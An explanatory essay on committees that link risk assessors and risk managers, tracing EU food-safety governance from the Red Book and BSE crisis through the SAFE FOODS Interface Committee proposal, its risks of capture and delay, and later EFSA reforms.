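# Committees that link risk assessors and risk managers, and their risks of capture and delay

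## Why risk assessment and risk management were separated, and what a linking committee does

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk management means choosing and carrying out measures in light of that estimate. Many governments give the two jobs to different people, and some to different organisations. For example, scientists estimate what a food additive or an air pollutant may do to human health, and officials or ministers decide whether to allow, restrict or ban it. A linking committee is a formal standing body in which the two groups meet, sometimes with stakeholders such as producers, consumer groups or affected communities. Governments and researchers have set up or proposed such committees for food, medicines, air quality, vaccines, industrial chemicals and, most recently, AI models.

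The artificial sweetener saccharin shows how the two jobs differ. An assessor asks whether saccharin can cause cancer, how the chance of cancer rises with the dose, how much saccharin people consume, and what those answers together imply for the population. The results can be very uncertain. Millstone (2025), a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, cites estimates for the United States that range from 0.22 to 1,144,000 extra cancer cases, all for the same intake of about 70 milligrams per person per day. Such estimates depend heavily on the mathematical model that assessors use to extrapolate from the high doses in animal tests to the doses people eat.

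A manager who receives any of these numbers still has to decide whether to ban saccharin, put a warning on the label or leave it alone. The choice depends partly on matters that toxicologists don't measure, such as what the sweetener is worth to people who avoid sugar.

### The Red Book and the BSE crisis

Disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde led the US Congress to request a study of how federal agencies assess risk. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book. It gave the field its standard vocabulary, including the four steps of the saccharin example: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation.

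The Red Book recommended a more limited separation of risk assessment from risk management than people often credit it with. In it, the National Research Council wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two, write down the basis of each assessment and have independent scientists review the major ones. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because it thought the basic problem was sparse data, which reorganisation would not fix. It also thought that assessors and managers needed to talk to each other, and that assessors in a separate body would respond less well to an agency's need for timely reports. The Council acknowledged that agencies differed too much for a clean comparison and that its view of reorganisation had to rest on judgement.

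Europe went further after the bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) disaster. BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed containing recycled animal protein. For years the British government believed that the risk to people was remote, and told the public so. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), from Britain's official BSE Inquiry, reported that over 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young.

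*The Creation of the European Food Authority* (Lafond, 2001) describes how a European Parliament inquiry criticised the committees that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive. The inquiry concluded in February 1997 that the committee system was so opaque that it allowed "national and/or industrial interests to infiltrate the Community decision-making process". It also regretted that Europe had no powerful food authority like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the FDA both assesses and manages risks, two tasks that Europe later separated.

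The Commission first put its scientific committees under the directorate responsible for consumer protection and made publishing minority opinions the rule. By 2000 it was proposing a new authority that would assess risks and communicate about them, but not manage them. It gave three reasons for keeping risk management for itself: giving that power to an agency would mean an "unwarranted dilution of democratic accountability", management had to stay connected to the Commission's control and inspection work, and any other arrangement would require a change to the EU treaties. Most member states wanted a sharp separation. At a ministers' meeting in March 2000, only Luxembourg considered this not always practicable.

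The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Risk managers must take into account EFSA's opinions, other legitimate factors and, where the science remains uncertain, the precautionary principle.

The BSE crisis supports separation less clearly than the sequence of events suggests. The BSE Inquiry found that the British agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. It did find slow bureaucracy, careless enforcement and silence about a possible risk to humans, but these were failings of management and communication. A separate assessment body would probably not have prevented them.

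### Three models of science and policy

These arrangements reflect different ideas of how science bears on policy. *Can food safety policy-making be both scientifically and democratically legitimated?* (Millstone, 2007) traces the development of these ideas from the late nineteenth century onwards. In the technocratic model, experts establish the facts and the right policy follows from them. This appeals to ministers because they can present an unpopular decision as somebody else's finding. But the evidence is often incomplete, as with saccharin, and even complete evidence would not settle how much risk to accept for which benefit. Millstone holds that the BSE crisis made the technocratic model unsustainable in Europe.

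In the decisionist model, scientific assessment comes before value judgements. Assessors report what they know, and managers then weigh it against cost, feasibility and what the public will accept. Ely, Stirling and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the General Framework*, note that this model closely matches the Red Book's scheme and that many fields have since adopted the division. Its main strength is that it makes scientists accountable for the estimate and politicians for the choice.

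However, value choices also enter before the assessment starts. Somebody has to decide which effects count as harm, what evidence is good enough and who gets the benefit of the doubt. When American regulators assessed a hormone that raises milk yields, they treated extra udder infections in the injected cows as a herd management problem, and so not as a risk to animal health. They could not have derived that choice from measurements. Lafond quotes the Commission making a similar admission about fishing quotas in December 2000, while its proposal for a strictly separate food authority was under consideration. The Commission observed that when scientists set a "safe" quantity of fish, they have already chosen an acceptable level of risk, by criteria that decision-makers may not fully understand.

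Millstone's *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?* calls the alternative the co-dynamic model, in which value choices frame the assessment and the assessment then informs further value choices about what to do. The National Research Council had partly anticipated this idea in the Red Book, which used the term "risk assessment policy" for the judgements, partly scientific and partly political, that assessors make when the data are insufficient. The Council wanted agencies to settle those judgements in uniform written guidelines, drafted by an independent scientific board, and to keep them apart from the wider social and economic questions of management. Under the co-dynamic model, managers should make those judgements because they have a mandate to do so.

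A manager who is allowed to choose the questions may pick ones that will produce a welcome answer, which is the influence that separation was supposed to remove. Defenders of the co-dynamic model reply that somebody has to choose the questions, and that it is better for an accountable person to do so openly. This seems right, but only if managers publish their choices before anyone knows the results.

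### Why separated bodies still need a link

Governments accepted a good part of the co-dynamic argument in July 2007, when the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body that sets food standards, adopted risk analysis principles. FAO (2007), the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, presented them as help for governments that set their own standards, especially for foods without a Codex standard.

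The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments* (2007) call for functional separation of assessment and management "to the degree practicable", and in the same paragraph describe interaction between the two groups as essential. Managers should set risk assessment policy before the assessment begins, "in consultation with risk assessors and all other interested parties". For saccharin, such a policy might state which model to use for low doses, whether tumours in rats count as evidence about people, and whether to calculate the risk separately for children. Managers should also give assessors a clear mandate and, where necessary, ask them how different measures would change the risk. When the assessment is finished, the assessors report their assumptions, uncertainties and minority opinions. Managers are then responsible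 for deciding what the uncertainty means for the decision.

Risk assessors and risk managers therefore have to deal with each other twice. Before the assessment, in the framing stage, they agree on its questions, scope and aims. In the evaluation stage that follows the assessment, someone judges whether the risks, costs and benefits are acceptable. The Codex principles prescribe consultation between the two groups but no body to hold it, and when managers don't do the framing, assessors tend to do it instead. Hartley (2014) pointed out that EFSA plays a significant part in making risk assessment policy through its own guidance documents. Millstone goes further and argues that managers in the EU, the United States and Britain still fail to give their advisers explicit instructions on framing.

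A linking committee is a standing body that holds one or both of these meetings. The Interface Committee, which the EU-funded SAFE FOODS project proposed for European food safety, is one of several designs. Managers could instead send a written mandate and invite public comments, but a committee allows the people who agreed the question to be in the room when the answer arrives. It also adds meetings and creates seats that people have reason to compete for.

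Six features are enough to describe any such committee and to compare it with others:

- Who appoints the members, and whether the same person can remove them.
- Who sits: assessors, managers, outside scientists, stakeholders or some mixture.
- Who votes, since some of those at the table may only speak or observe.
- Who decides in the end, and whether that person must explain a departure from the committee's advice.
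- What the committee publishes, including its questions, its members' interests and any dissent.
- What deadline applies, and what happens if the committee misses it.

### Capture, representativeness and delay

Capture is a steady bias in a committee's advice towards one party's interest. The party usually suspected is the regulated firm. Millstone alleges this kind of capture at EFSA, citing the agency's 2013 assessment of the sweetener aspartame. By Millstone's count, EFSA treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that gave no indication of harm, but none of the 73 that indicated possible harm. Millstone connects such patterns to advisers who also work as paid consultants for the companies whose products they judge. The count alone does not establish whether EFSA was biased or the studies really differed in quality. Finding out would require checking whether EFSA applied the same tests to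 both groups.

Officials as well as firms can capture a committee, because an official who picks the members can get agreeable advice without ever giving an instruction. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, in the part on how Congress and agencies should create advisory committees, requires safeguards against inappropriate influence "by the appointing authority or by any special interest".

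The members who know the most can also capture a committee. Just Food's *UK caused BSE fiasco says EU Parliament* reported from the Parliament's inquiry that five of the nine members of the EU's Scientific Veterinary Committee were British, usually with a British chairman. The imbalance may have been innocent, because Britain had by far the most cases of BSE and therefore many of the experts, but it still gave the country with the most to lose a majority. Just Food's inference that Britain could use this position for a cover-up goes beyond the inquiry's findings. The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis* reported that the inquiry stopped short of accusing either Britain or the Commission of a deliberate cover-up.

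Representativeness is how closely the members reflect the people and interests that the decision affects. The same US law requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, one judge wrote that this phrase was not too vague for a court to apply, and that Congress had meant to ensure that directly affected groups would have some representation.

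This aim makes capture harder to prevent. Food rules directly affect food companies, so a representative committee includes them, which lets them press their case from inside. The Codex Alimentarius Commission wants the experts who assess a risk to be independent of the interests involved, but it also wants all interested parties consulted on risk assessment policy. A single linking committee may have to meet both demands.

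Delay is the time a committee adds to a decision, measured against a legal deadline or comparable decisions made without the committee. Time spent on an assessment that the manager would have needed anyway does not count. As an example of delay, the BSE Inquiry found that the government sometimes sought independent experts' advice when it could have decided "more swiftly and satisfactorily" on its own.

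The harm from delay depends on whether the product is already on sale. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, distinguished two kinds of regulation in the United States. Under what Huber called screening, a company needs permission before it can sell something new, such as a drug or a pesticide. Delay keeps the product off the market, so the company loses sales while its patent runs down, and if the product is a good drug, patients go without it. Under standard setting, an existing product or practice continues until an agency acts, so delay leaves people exposed to its risks and lets the company put off the cost of complying.

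The burden of proof differs too. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show a significant risk before it could tighten the limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer. The FDA can refuse a new food additive if the manufacturer has not shown it to be safe. Huber argued that American law treats new products too harshly, but the difference in who loses from delay holds whether or not he is right. A manufacturer waiting for approval therefore wants a quick answer from a committee, while one whose product is already on sale gains from every request for another study. In restriction cases, then, delay can itself be a sign of capture, though an honest wish for better evidence would look much the same from outside.

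Regulators can reduce this effect by acting before the assessment is complete. Under European Union food law, they may adopt provisional measures when they have identified a possible harm but scientific uncertainty persists, provided the measures are proportionate and reviewed within a reasonable time.

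## The Interface Committee proposed for European food safety

The SAFE FOODS research project designed the Interface Committee to hold both meetings between assessors and managers, the one before the assessment and the one after it. The project ran from April 2004 to June 2008, with 37 partner institutions and a budget of €14.6 million, over two thirds of it from the European Union. Much of its work was unrelated to committees, such as profiling the chemistry of potatoes and maize or modelling how much of various contaminants people eat, but one group studied institutions. *Towards safer foods and more democratic decisions* (König, 2007), an interim account from inside the project, reported this group's finding that assessors and managers most needed to coordinate during framing and evaluation.

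At the time, EFSA and the Commission handled framing and evaluation informally. Commission staff observed EFSA's expert panels, EFSA staff observed Commission meetings, and the two talked throughout, but they didn't always record their discussions. König (2010) added in *Compatibility of the SAFE FOODS Risk Analysis Framework* that EFSA's opinion was usually the only published advice behind a Commission proposal. The SAFE FOODS project aimed to put framing and evaluation on the record and let outsiders take part.

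### Who sits and who decides

In *The SAFE FOODS framework for integrated risk analysis of food*, Knudsen (2010) proposed a committee of 20 members, headed by a risk manager. A third would be risk managers, a third independent scientific experts, and a third stakeholders with economic or consumer interests, so each group would have six or seven seats. If the stakeholders split theirs evenly, industry and consumers would have three or four each.

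The committee runs a five-step procedure: framing, risk assessment, evaluation, risk management and review. Knudsen strictly separated the responsibilities of managers from those of scientists and stakeholders, and argued that this allowed wider participation "without violation of the delegation-of-power rule".

Under that rule, the EU's politically accountable institutions may not hand political choices to unelected experts or interest groups. König illustrated it with a court case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. The Commission's scientific committee on animal nutrition did not consider this use an immediate risk to public health. The EU withdrew the antibiotic's authorisation anyway because of the remaining uncertainty, and the drug company Pfizer sued. In 2002 the European Court of First Instance upheld the withdrawal, ruling that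 the Commission and the Council of Ministers may disregard expert opinion because members of expert committees have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities".

König concluded that a body mixing officials, scientists and interest groups may advise but not decide. Commission officials must summarise the results of framing and evaluation, but they choose how to use those results when they write the assessors' instructions or draft a decision. The committee therefore has a smaller role than it would if it ran the procedure, and the 13 or 14 members who are not managers have, in effect, only a right to be heard.

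The legal test concerns only who holds the power to decide. A committee could pass it and still have a lot of influence if officials found it awkward to depart from a published report.

### The five steps, applied to insect-resistant maize

*Food Safety Governance* (2009), edited by Marion Dreyer and Ortwin Renn from the project's research on institutions, includes a case study of maize with an added gene for Cry1Ab. This protein, from a soil bacterium, kills certain caterpillars that eat the crop. *Safety is just the start if we want good regulation* (2008), by Ely, who also wrote the case study, describes how the stages would apply to genetically modified (GM) crops in general. An application to grow Cry1Ab maize in the EU might go roughly as follows.

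In framing, managers, scientists and stakeholders try to reach a shared understanding of the issue, the aims of regulation and the measures available. A conservation group might ask whether the maize pollen harms butterflies, a worry that research on monarch butterflies had made public. Organic farmers might ask who pays if the maize cross-pollinates their own maize. The company might prefer only to compare the new grain with ordinary maize. The members record where they agree and disagree, propose criteria for ranking the options, and suggest what to monitor if farmers start growing the crop. Commission officials use this record to write the terms of reference, which set out the questions for the assessors to answer and the expertise and data to use.

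The assessors then work alone. *The Process of Assessment*, another chapter of the book, gives this stage largely to EFSA (Ely and Stirling, 2009). The assessors first screen the threat to choose a suitable kind of assessment. A conventional risk assessment is enough when the data allow confident estimates of how likely and how severe the effects are. When the probabilities are unclear or disputed, which the project called uncertainty, the assessors carry out a more thorough precautionary assessment. When people disagree about values or about what the consequences mean, which the project called socio-political ambiguity, the assessors use a concern assessment to examine those disagreements.

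Cry1Ab maize could plausibly need all three. Toxicologists can test whether the protein harms people who eat it. Its effects on butterfly populations over many seasons are harder to estimate. Many Europeans also objected to GM crops because of questions that toxicity tests can't answer: who would control the technology, who would benefit and who would carry the risks.

The proposal is less clear about who should choose between these forms of assessment. Ely's article places the choice in the framing stage, as part of the terms of reference, while the book chapter leaves it to the assessors, who screen using criteria developed in earlier reviews. The difference matters because toxicologists have no special training in judging whether a crop is socially contentious.

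EFSA's legal remit also limits it to estimating the probability and severity of health effects, so the Commission's health directorate would have to organise studies of social and economic effects. Even comparing two health effects can go beyond the remit. For example, the maize might contain fewer fungal toxins because insects damage it less, but also cause allergies in a few people. Comparing these effects requires a common scale, such as quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length of life with its quality. König suggested that EFSA could estimate the probabilities while a separate group surveyed the public about how bad each condition is. A single report would then combine the results.

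König also thought that the delegation rule restricts experts from carrying out complex economic assessments. But the Commission policy that König quoted only forbids giving experts "decision-making power" in areas that require such assessments. It would seem to allow economists who only prepare a study for officials.

In evaluation, the committee compares the risks, costs and benefits and considers who bears or receives them. With the maize, growers might save on insecticide while their neighbours pay to keep crops separate, and the uncertainty about the effect on butterflies might remain. The members produce a report that recommends measures from several perspectives. König wanted it to show managers how most of the group would rank the options and which views were irreconcilable. Several risk managers told the project that more concrete information about the consequences of different measures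 would make their jobs easier.

Risk management is then up to the officials, who might propose approving the maize with labelling and monitoring, or refusing it. Even the manager who chaired the Interface Committee would not make the final decision. Under the rules König described, a regulatory committee of member state representatives voted on the Commission's proposal. If it did not support the proposal, the question went to the Council of Ministers, and if the Council took no decision within three months, the Commission adopted its own proposal.

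For a GM crop, the officials may also be unable to use everything in the evaluation report. When the EU revised its law on releasing GM organisms, it decided after long discussion not to provide a legal basis for judging them on social and economic impacts. König thought that the "other legitimate factors" and the precautionary principle in general food law could fill this gap. That might work where the science is uncertain, but a refusal based only on who controls the seed would be much harder to defend in court.

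The last step is review. Applicants who want to grow GM crops in the EU already had to submit a monitoring plan, and monitoring could show, for example, that butterflies were declining near fields of GM maize. Officials would then check the decision, the process that led to it and the legislation behind it, and could start the framing again.

### The Internet Forum and the participation guide

Because a committee of twenty could not include everyone with a view on GM maize, Knudsen planned an Internet Forum through which it would communicate with interested parties and the wider public during the process, alongside press conferences and interviews. The project had reason to want something better than the Commission's usual online questionnaires. At a workshop in March 2007, one participant called these "narrow and inflexible" and thought officials had designed them to get the answers they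 wanted. Most participants were less critical, and many appreciated having some way to contribute. König still doubted that electronic tools would always be adequate for evaluation if they did not let people deliberate together.

In *A Structured Approach to Participation*, Dreyer and Renn (2009) took the committee and the online consultation as the starting point and offered a guide for deciding when a case needs more participation. The user of the guide considers the purpose of participation at the current stage and how uncertain and ambiguous the case is.

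In Ely's account, participation in framing opens the choices behind the assessment to discussion and makes the terms of reference more legitimate. During the assessment, it brings in more sources of knowledge, such as farmers who know how pollen drifts across their land. In evaluation, it supports the value judgements about which risks people will tolerate, and in management it helps officials choose measures and carry them out. When uncertainty or ambiguity is high, Ely wanted participation to go further in assessment, evaluation and management.

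Most food decisions would not need this longer process. According to EUFIC's *EU SAFE FOODS project questions the current approach to food risk analysis* (2008), many practitioners thought the classical model of assessment, management and communication still suited routine decisions on uncontroversial issues. A contaminant with good dose data and no public dispute could go through with little more than the usual consultation, while Cry1Ab maize would go through the longer process.

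The guide's weak point is that somebody has to rate the uncertainty and ambiguity. A manager who wants a quick approval could rate a case as uncontroversial and so keep critics out, though publishing the rating with reasons would make this harder. Opponents of a product could also make its case more ambiguous by campaigning against it. Publishing the rating would do little about that, and arguably nothing should be done, since the ambiguity category is meant to capture public opposition.

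### Whether the framework needs a committee

The project's members differed in how much importance they gave the committee. In Knudsen's version, it runs the whole procedure. Frewer, Koenig and colleagues (2010), in *The SAFE FOODS framework for improved risk analysis of foods*, summarised the project's proposal as three main changes: a formal framing stage, a broader assessment that includes benefits and economic and social impacts, and an added evaluation stage. They also recommended a public report on each stage. None of these changes requires a standing committee, and during framing, the different groups would work together only "as needed".

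The book makes the Interface Committee optional, as Dreyer and Renn wrote their guide for the committee or, if none was set up, for the Commission alone. Vos and Wendler (2009), in *Legal and Institutional Aspects of the General Framework*, explained that the EU could adopt the framework's procedures and methods without major structural changes, but recommended some limited institutional changes to make it easier to set the terms of reference and carry out the evaluation.

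If the Commission acted alone, it could invite the people who know most about each case. Butterfly conservationists would have a good claim to be consulted about Cry1Ab maize, but they would probably not hold a permanent seat on a food committee. But officials who choose new participants each time can leave out people whose views are inconvenient. A standing committee fixes most of the seats before anyone knows which product will come up. It also brings the same people back for the evaluation, which König thought would help them understand the issue and each other's views. However, lobbyists also know in advance whom they have to persuade.

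### What the chair and the stakeholders could control

A risk manager chairing the committee would have considerable influence over the agenda and pace of its meetings. Commission officials would also write the summary of what the committee said and decide what to do with it. König acknowledged the criticism that participants' views would reach the decision only after the Commission had filtered them, but argued that the decisions involve public money and should be made by the people with authority over it. König also argued that officials become more accountable to a group after consulting it face to face, especially if they publish the records of framing and evaluation.

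The second argument depends on who writes those records. If the chair's staff draft them and the other members cannot add a dissent, the published records may show only the chair's version. The project wanted framing to document disagreement as well as consensus, which is a partial safeguard. König also expected formal records to help the courts, because judges reviewing a decision ask whether officials followed the procedure and acted reasonably.

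Having a risk manager chair the committee may also not reassure people who already suspect the managers' motives. The project's own research found that consumers care whether food risk managers mainly want to protect health or to promote their own economic or political interests.

With a third of the seats, stakeholders would be present at both stages, see the arguments early and be able to ask for a particular question to be considered. But they would have too few seats to be broadly represented. König listed four main food industry lobby groups in Brussels, for retailers, food manufacturers, pesticide makers and biotechnology companies. These four would fill all the economic seats, leaving none for farmers. The consumer groups that sought a say in EU policy usually came from two or three of the larger countries, such as the UK, although attitudes to food were likely to differ across the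 27 member states of the time.

The number of members from each group could matter even though the committee only advises, because a report showing how most members ranked the options puts pressure on anyone who disagrees. If managers joined in the ranking, seven managers and four industry members would make a majority of 11 without any scientists or consumer members. Seven managers and four consumer members would also make 11, so the arrangement favours the managers, who need only a few allies from any one group, rather than industry in particular.

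Industry has a greater advantage outside the committee, because a company that wants approval for a new food usually compiles the data package, including much of the safety data and its own risk assessment. Consumer members would have to question this material without comparable data, and would depend on the committee's scientists to point out what was missing. König was relaxed about the companies' role, because a large firm with a reputation to protect does not want a harmful product on the market either. This is more reassuring about sudden food poisoning, which would quickly damage the brand, than about a slow decline in butterflies that nobody could trace to one company.

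The choice of scientists also needs some care. Knudsen asked for independent experts, while Ely wanted the assessors themselves to contribute to framing and evaluation. If the scientific members also sat on the EFSA panel that assessed the maize, they would be helping to judge their own work. If they did not, the committee would need someone from EFSA to explain the assessment, or it would lose much of its value as a link between assessors and managers.

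Framing by interested parties could also bias the science. The project replied that scientists already frame the questions by their own professional norms and may overlook what matters most to other people. Under the proposal, outsiders would help to choose the questions but would have no part in EFSA's answers. This is a good reply to the charge that stakeholders would rewrite the results, but the choice of question can also bias them. If the committee asked EFSA to compare insects in Cry1Ab maize with insects in ordinary maize sprayed with insecticide, the new crop would probably look good. Compared with unsprayed maize, it may look worse. Both comparisons could be scientifically sound, but the company would want the first and the conservation group the second.

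EU law already provided one protection by allowing EFSA to take up scientific questions on its own initiative. EFSA could run the comparison that the committee had left out if it had the staff and time. The committee could avoid the quarrel by asking for both comparisons, but the terms of reference would keep growing if it settled every disagreement this way. Ely hoped that a clear framing stage would prevent overly burdensome assessments. That would require a chair willing to refuse some requests, and opponents of a new crop, who gain from delay, have little reason to withdraw theirs. König accepted that the new routines might be an extra burden at first and suggested that they could eventually save time on coordination, but estimated neither effect.

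## How European practitioners received the proposal, and what the EU did instead

The SAFE FOODS project asked food safety experts for their views while still developing its framework. Most agreed that food risk analysis needed to change, but their answers are little evidence of whether a standing Interface Committee was the right change. The EU never created one. Instead, it spread parts of the committee's job across several existing and new forums, and later debated at length why food assessments take so long.

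### A survey of food safety experts

*The views of key stakeholders on an evolving food risk governance framework* (Wentholt, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) used the Delphi method. Researchers using this method question a panel more than once and, between rounds, show members each other's arguments anonymously, which makes it harder for senior or talkative people to sway the rest. The first questionnaire had 36 questions, and the researchers treated a matter as agreed if more than 75% of the panel gave the same answer. The second questionnaire returned to the disputed points and added some new ones.

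Project members drew up the invitation lists from people they knew in the field, aiming for equal numbers of risk managers, risk assessors, risk communicators and members of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They invited 106 people in the EU, of whom 33 answered the first round and 21 the second. They also invited 60 people outside the EU, of whom 19 answered the first round and 12 the second. The panellists' employers included EFSA, the Commission, Nestlé, Unilever and the World Health Organization.

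In the EU panel, 78% thought the current process needed to change, as did 94% of the panel outside the EU. Panellists wanted better framing, and assessments that covered benefits and non-health effects. Those outside the EU also thought assessors and managers should communicate better. Much the same problems had led the project to propose a committee.

Panellists were less sure that framing and evaluation should be separate stages. Most accepted the order of the stages (84% in the EU panel and 74% in the other), but one thought evaluation was just the conclusion of the assessment. Another would have put framing, assessment and evaluation all under risk assessment. Others liked having stages where assessors and managers met, because the two groups needed to plan together.

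The researchers also asked who should take part at each stage. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of the EU panel that wanted the group involved, followed by the percentage of the non-EU panel. All figures come from the first round.

| Group | Framing | Assessment | Evaluation | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory institutions | 75 / 100 | 61 / 75 | 75 / 88 | 82 / 94 |
| Scientific institutions | 68 / 81 | 82 / 94 | 64 / 75 | 53 / 69 |
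| Consumer associations | 89 / 75 | 46 / 31 | 68 / 50 | 50 / 81 |
| Environmental organisations | 79 / 63 | 54 / 25 | 71 / 44 | 57 / 56 |
| Industry | 78 / 75 | 57 / 44 | 64 / 50 | 50 / 75 |
| Farmers' organisations | 68 / 75 | 36 / 25 | 50 / 50 | 43 / 75 |
| Retailers and trade organisations | 75 / 63 | 43 / 25 | 64 / 44 | 43 / 81 |
| Other NGOs | 64 / 56 | 29 / 12 | 43 / 37 | 32 / 69 |
| General public | 71 / 56 | 25 / 12 | 46 / 31 | 39 / 75 |

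The panels' answers matched the plan for the Interface Committee's first meeting, on framing, better than the plan for its second, on evaluation. At the framing stage, 89% of the EU panel wanted consumer associations involved, more than wanted regulators or scientists. Support for involving stakeholders was lower at the evaluation stage, where the non-EU panel was evenly split on whether to include consumer associations, industry and farmers. The non-EU panel preferred to involve these groups in risk management, which the SAFE FOODS project had reserved for officials.

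More of the EU panel wanted industry to take part in the assessment itself (57%) than wanted consumer associations to do so (46%). One likely reason is that companies hold much of the data. Some panellists outside the EU suggested that stakeholders could supply data to the assessors without taking part in the assessment. All these percentages describe very few people, though, and in a panel of 19, one person accounts for about five percentage points.

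Support for a broader assessment fell after panellists read each other's arguments. Between the rounds, the share who wanted data on social risks fell from 73% to 60% in the EU panel, and the share who wanted data on economic risks fell from 63% to 42% in the other panel. Wentholt and colleagues attributed the decline to the arguments, but about a third of each panel had dropped out by the later round, which could explain some of it.

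### What the experts objected to

Panellists expected the framework to take a lot of time and labour, and therefore money. One in the EU pointed out that more groups and more assessments would lengthen the schedule. Another pointed out that many regulators had little experience of working with so many participants. Some doubted that the framework could cope with a food crisis. One said it lacked a fast track, such as a screening group permanently on alert.

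One EU panellist wanted a single group to be responsible for risk management, with "no diffusion of responsibility", but favoured broad consultation at every other stage. The Interface Committee could only advise, but an official defending an unpopular decision could still have cited its report to deflect responsibility.

Wentholt and colleagues, who included König and other members of the project, accepted much of this. They agreed that regulators would want to see that the framework could work within an acceptable time before adopting it, and that somebody had to set criteria for when to use it. They still thought the framework was worth pursuing, but did not estimate how long it would take or what it would cost.

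The survey is weak evidence of what practitioners in general thought. The panel was small and came from the project's own contacts, and two thirds of the people invited did not reply. Only five EU panellists listed risk management among their areas of expertise in the first round, and two in the second, although more listed policy making. The survey therefore collected few views from the kind of official who would have had to chair the committee.

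It is also unclear whether anyone on the panel was thinking about a committee. Wentholt and colleagues never mention one in their article. They write of "interface stages" and of interested parties, experts and officials working together. They did not print the questionnaires, though they offered copies on request, so readers of the article cannot tell whether any question named the committee. A panel member could have agreed with every stage of the framework without wanting a committee.

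Atkins and Norman gave a risk manager's view in the project's own book, *Commentaries on the Revised General Framework*, writing from the perspective of Britain's Food Standards Agency. They argued that decisions on food safety win trust through transparent use of evidence, and that officials have a duty to explain how each kind of evidence and analysis contributed to the outcome. A mixed committee could find this difficult. If its report only ranked the options for Cry1Ab maize, a reader could not tell whether concern about butterflies, allergies or growers' costs had swayed the members. The report would have to present the health evidence separately from the costs and the members' preferences.

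### The forums that the EU uses

The Commission consults stakeholders through its Advisory Group on the Food Chain and Animal and Plant Health. EFSA has a Stakeholder Bureau and holds a yearly Stakeholder Forum, which comes closest to bringing assessors, managers and stakeholders together. EFSA (2025) reported that 105 people attended the November 2025 forum in Brussels, including Commission officials and representatives of industry, farmers, consumers and environmental groups. They discussed EFSA's speed, guidance and use of data. But a one-day meeting about how EFSA works in general does not settle which questions to ask about a particular crop, or whether its risks are acceptable.

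Stakeholders also have seats on EFSA's management board. Judging by the attendance list in the minutes of its June 2026 meeting (EFSA, 2026), the board has 35 members: one for each of the 27 member states, two each for the Commission and the European Parliament, and one each for consumer organisations, environmental NGOs, farmers and industry. The board deals with budgets and performance, and appoints the scientists on EFSA's expert panels. Commission officials and interest groups therefore help to choose the assessors, a power the Interface Committee would not have had. However, the interest groups hold only four of the 35 seats, so they have little chance of controlling an appointment.

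None of these bodies has to agree the terms of reference for an assessment. When the Commission wants advice on a general problem, such as a contaminant found in many foods, it sends EFSA a request. Under EU food law, EFSA may propose changes to an unclear request in consultation with whoever made it, and no stakeholders need to be present. These discussions may also start too late. At the June 2026 board meeting, the French representative suggested that EFSA, national agencies and risk managers should coordinate before the Commission formally issues a mandate, to avoid duplicating work and to align their priorities. This would create a framing stage that included only officials and scientists.

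When a product needs approval, the question is largely the same each time, and EFSA's guidance documents specify the data the applicant must supply. Much of the framing now happens when EFSA writes these documents, and its catalogue held 281 of them by late 2025. EFSA now consults earlier and more often when it writes guidance, holds expert hearings, and checks that the requirements are feasible. Stakeholders at the 2025 forum still asked for a scoping paper.

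EFSA's guidance on GM animals shows what such consultation can leave out. *The Challenges of Consulting the Public on Science Policy* reports that the Commission asked for the guidance in 2007 and that EFSA's working groups had already drafted the environmental part when the public saw it in June 2012. EFSA received 720 comments from 35 parties, including nine government bodies, 11 public interest groups, ten individuals and just one company, Oxitec, which develops GM insects.

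EFSA had announced that it would not take account of comments on "policy or risk management aspects", so it did not address comments on ethics or social effects. Those subjects were the Commission's responsibility. The article recommended that EFSA and the Commission jointly provide a public space for debating them, alongside EFSA's scientific consultation. The Interface Committee's framing meeting could have been such a space, at least for people who had a seat at it.

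### More separation after 2019

By then the EU was becoming more worried about the links between assessors and managers than about the gaps between them. El Gemayel (2024), in *The Role of Risk Analysis in EU Food Governance*, recounts that an official review of food law in 2018 found problems of independence and transparency in risk assessment, and traced them to strong links between assessment and management. The Transparency Regulation followed in 2019. It requires companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission, and EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit. It also lets the Commission request further studies to check disputed evidence, and gives every member state a seat on EFSA's board.

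The SAFE FOODS project had wanted more contact between risk assessors and risk managers, but it also objected to unrecorded contact, so its advice conflicts with this less than it seems to. Making companies' studies public would also have helped the consumer members of an Interface Committee. But the regulation did so without creating a forum to discuss what questions the evidence should answer.

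### Who gains influence in these forums

Bengtsson (2011), in *Frame dynamics and stakeholders in risk governance*, used documents, interviews in Brussels and Sweden, and observation to study stakeholder participation at EFSA and the Commission's health directorate. Both organisations sought stakeholders' knowledge, but Bengtsson concluded that participation took place "in the shadow of hierarchy", because policymakers organised the meetings and kept firm control of them. An Interface Committee chaired by a risk manager might well have worked the same way.

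Stakeholders could still change policy by changing what people thought the problem was. Bengtsson's main case was a dispute over imported animal feed. Exporting countries often approved a GM crop before the EU did, and under the EU's zero-tolerance policy even a trace of an unapproved crop could keep a shipment out. The dispute began as an argument about safety and became one about security, which was more urgent for livestock farmers who relied on imported feed. Public and private bodies exchanged and reworked data until it counted as expertise rather than lobbying. According to Bengtsson, this helped stakeholders influence legislation.

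Even if a committee divided its seats equally between industry and consumers, people without a vote or even a seat could have shaped its question months earlier. Publishing the terms of reference would not reveal their influence unless officials also published who had sent them data and drafts.

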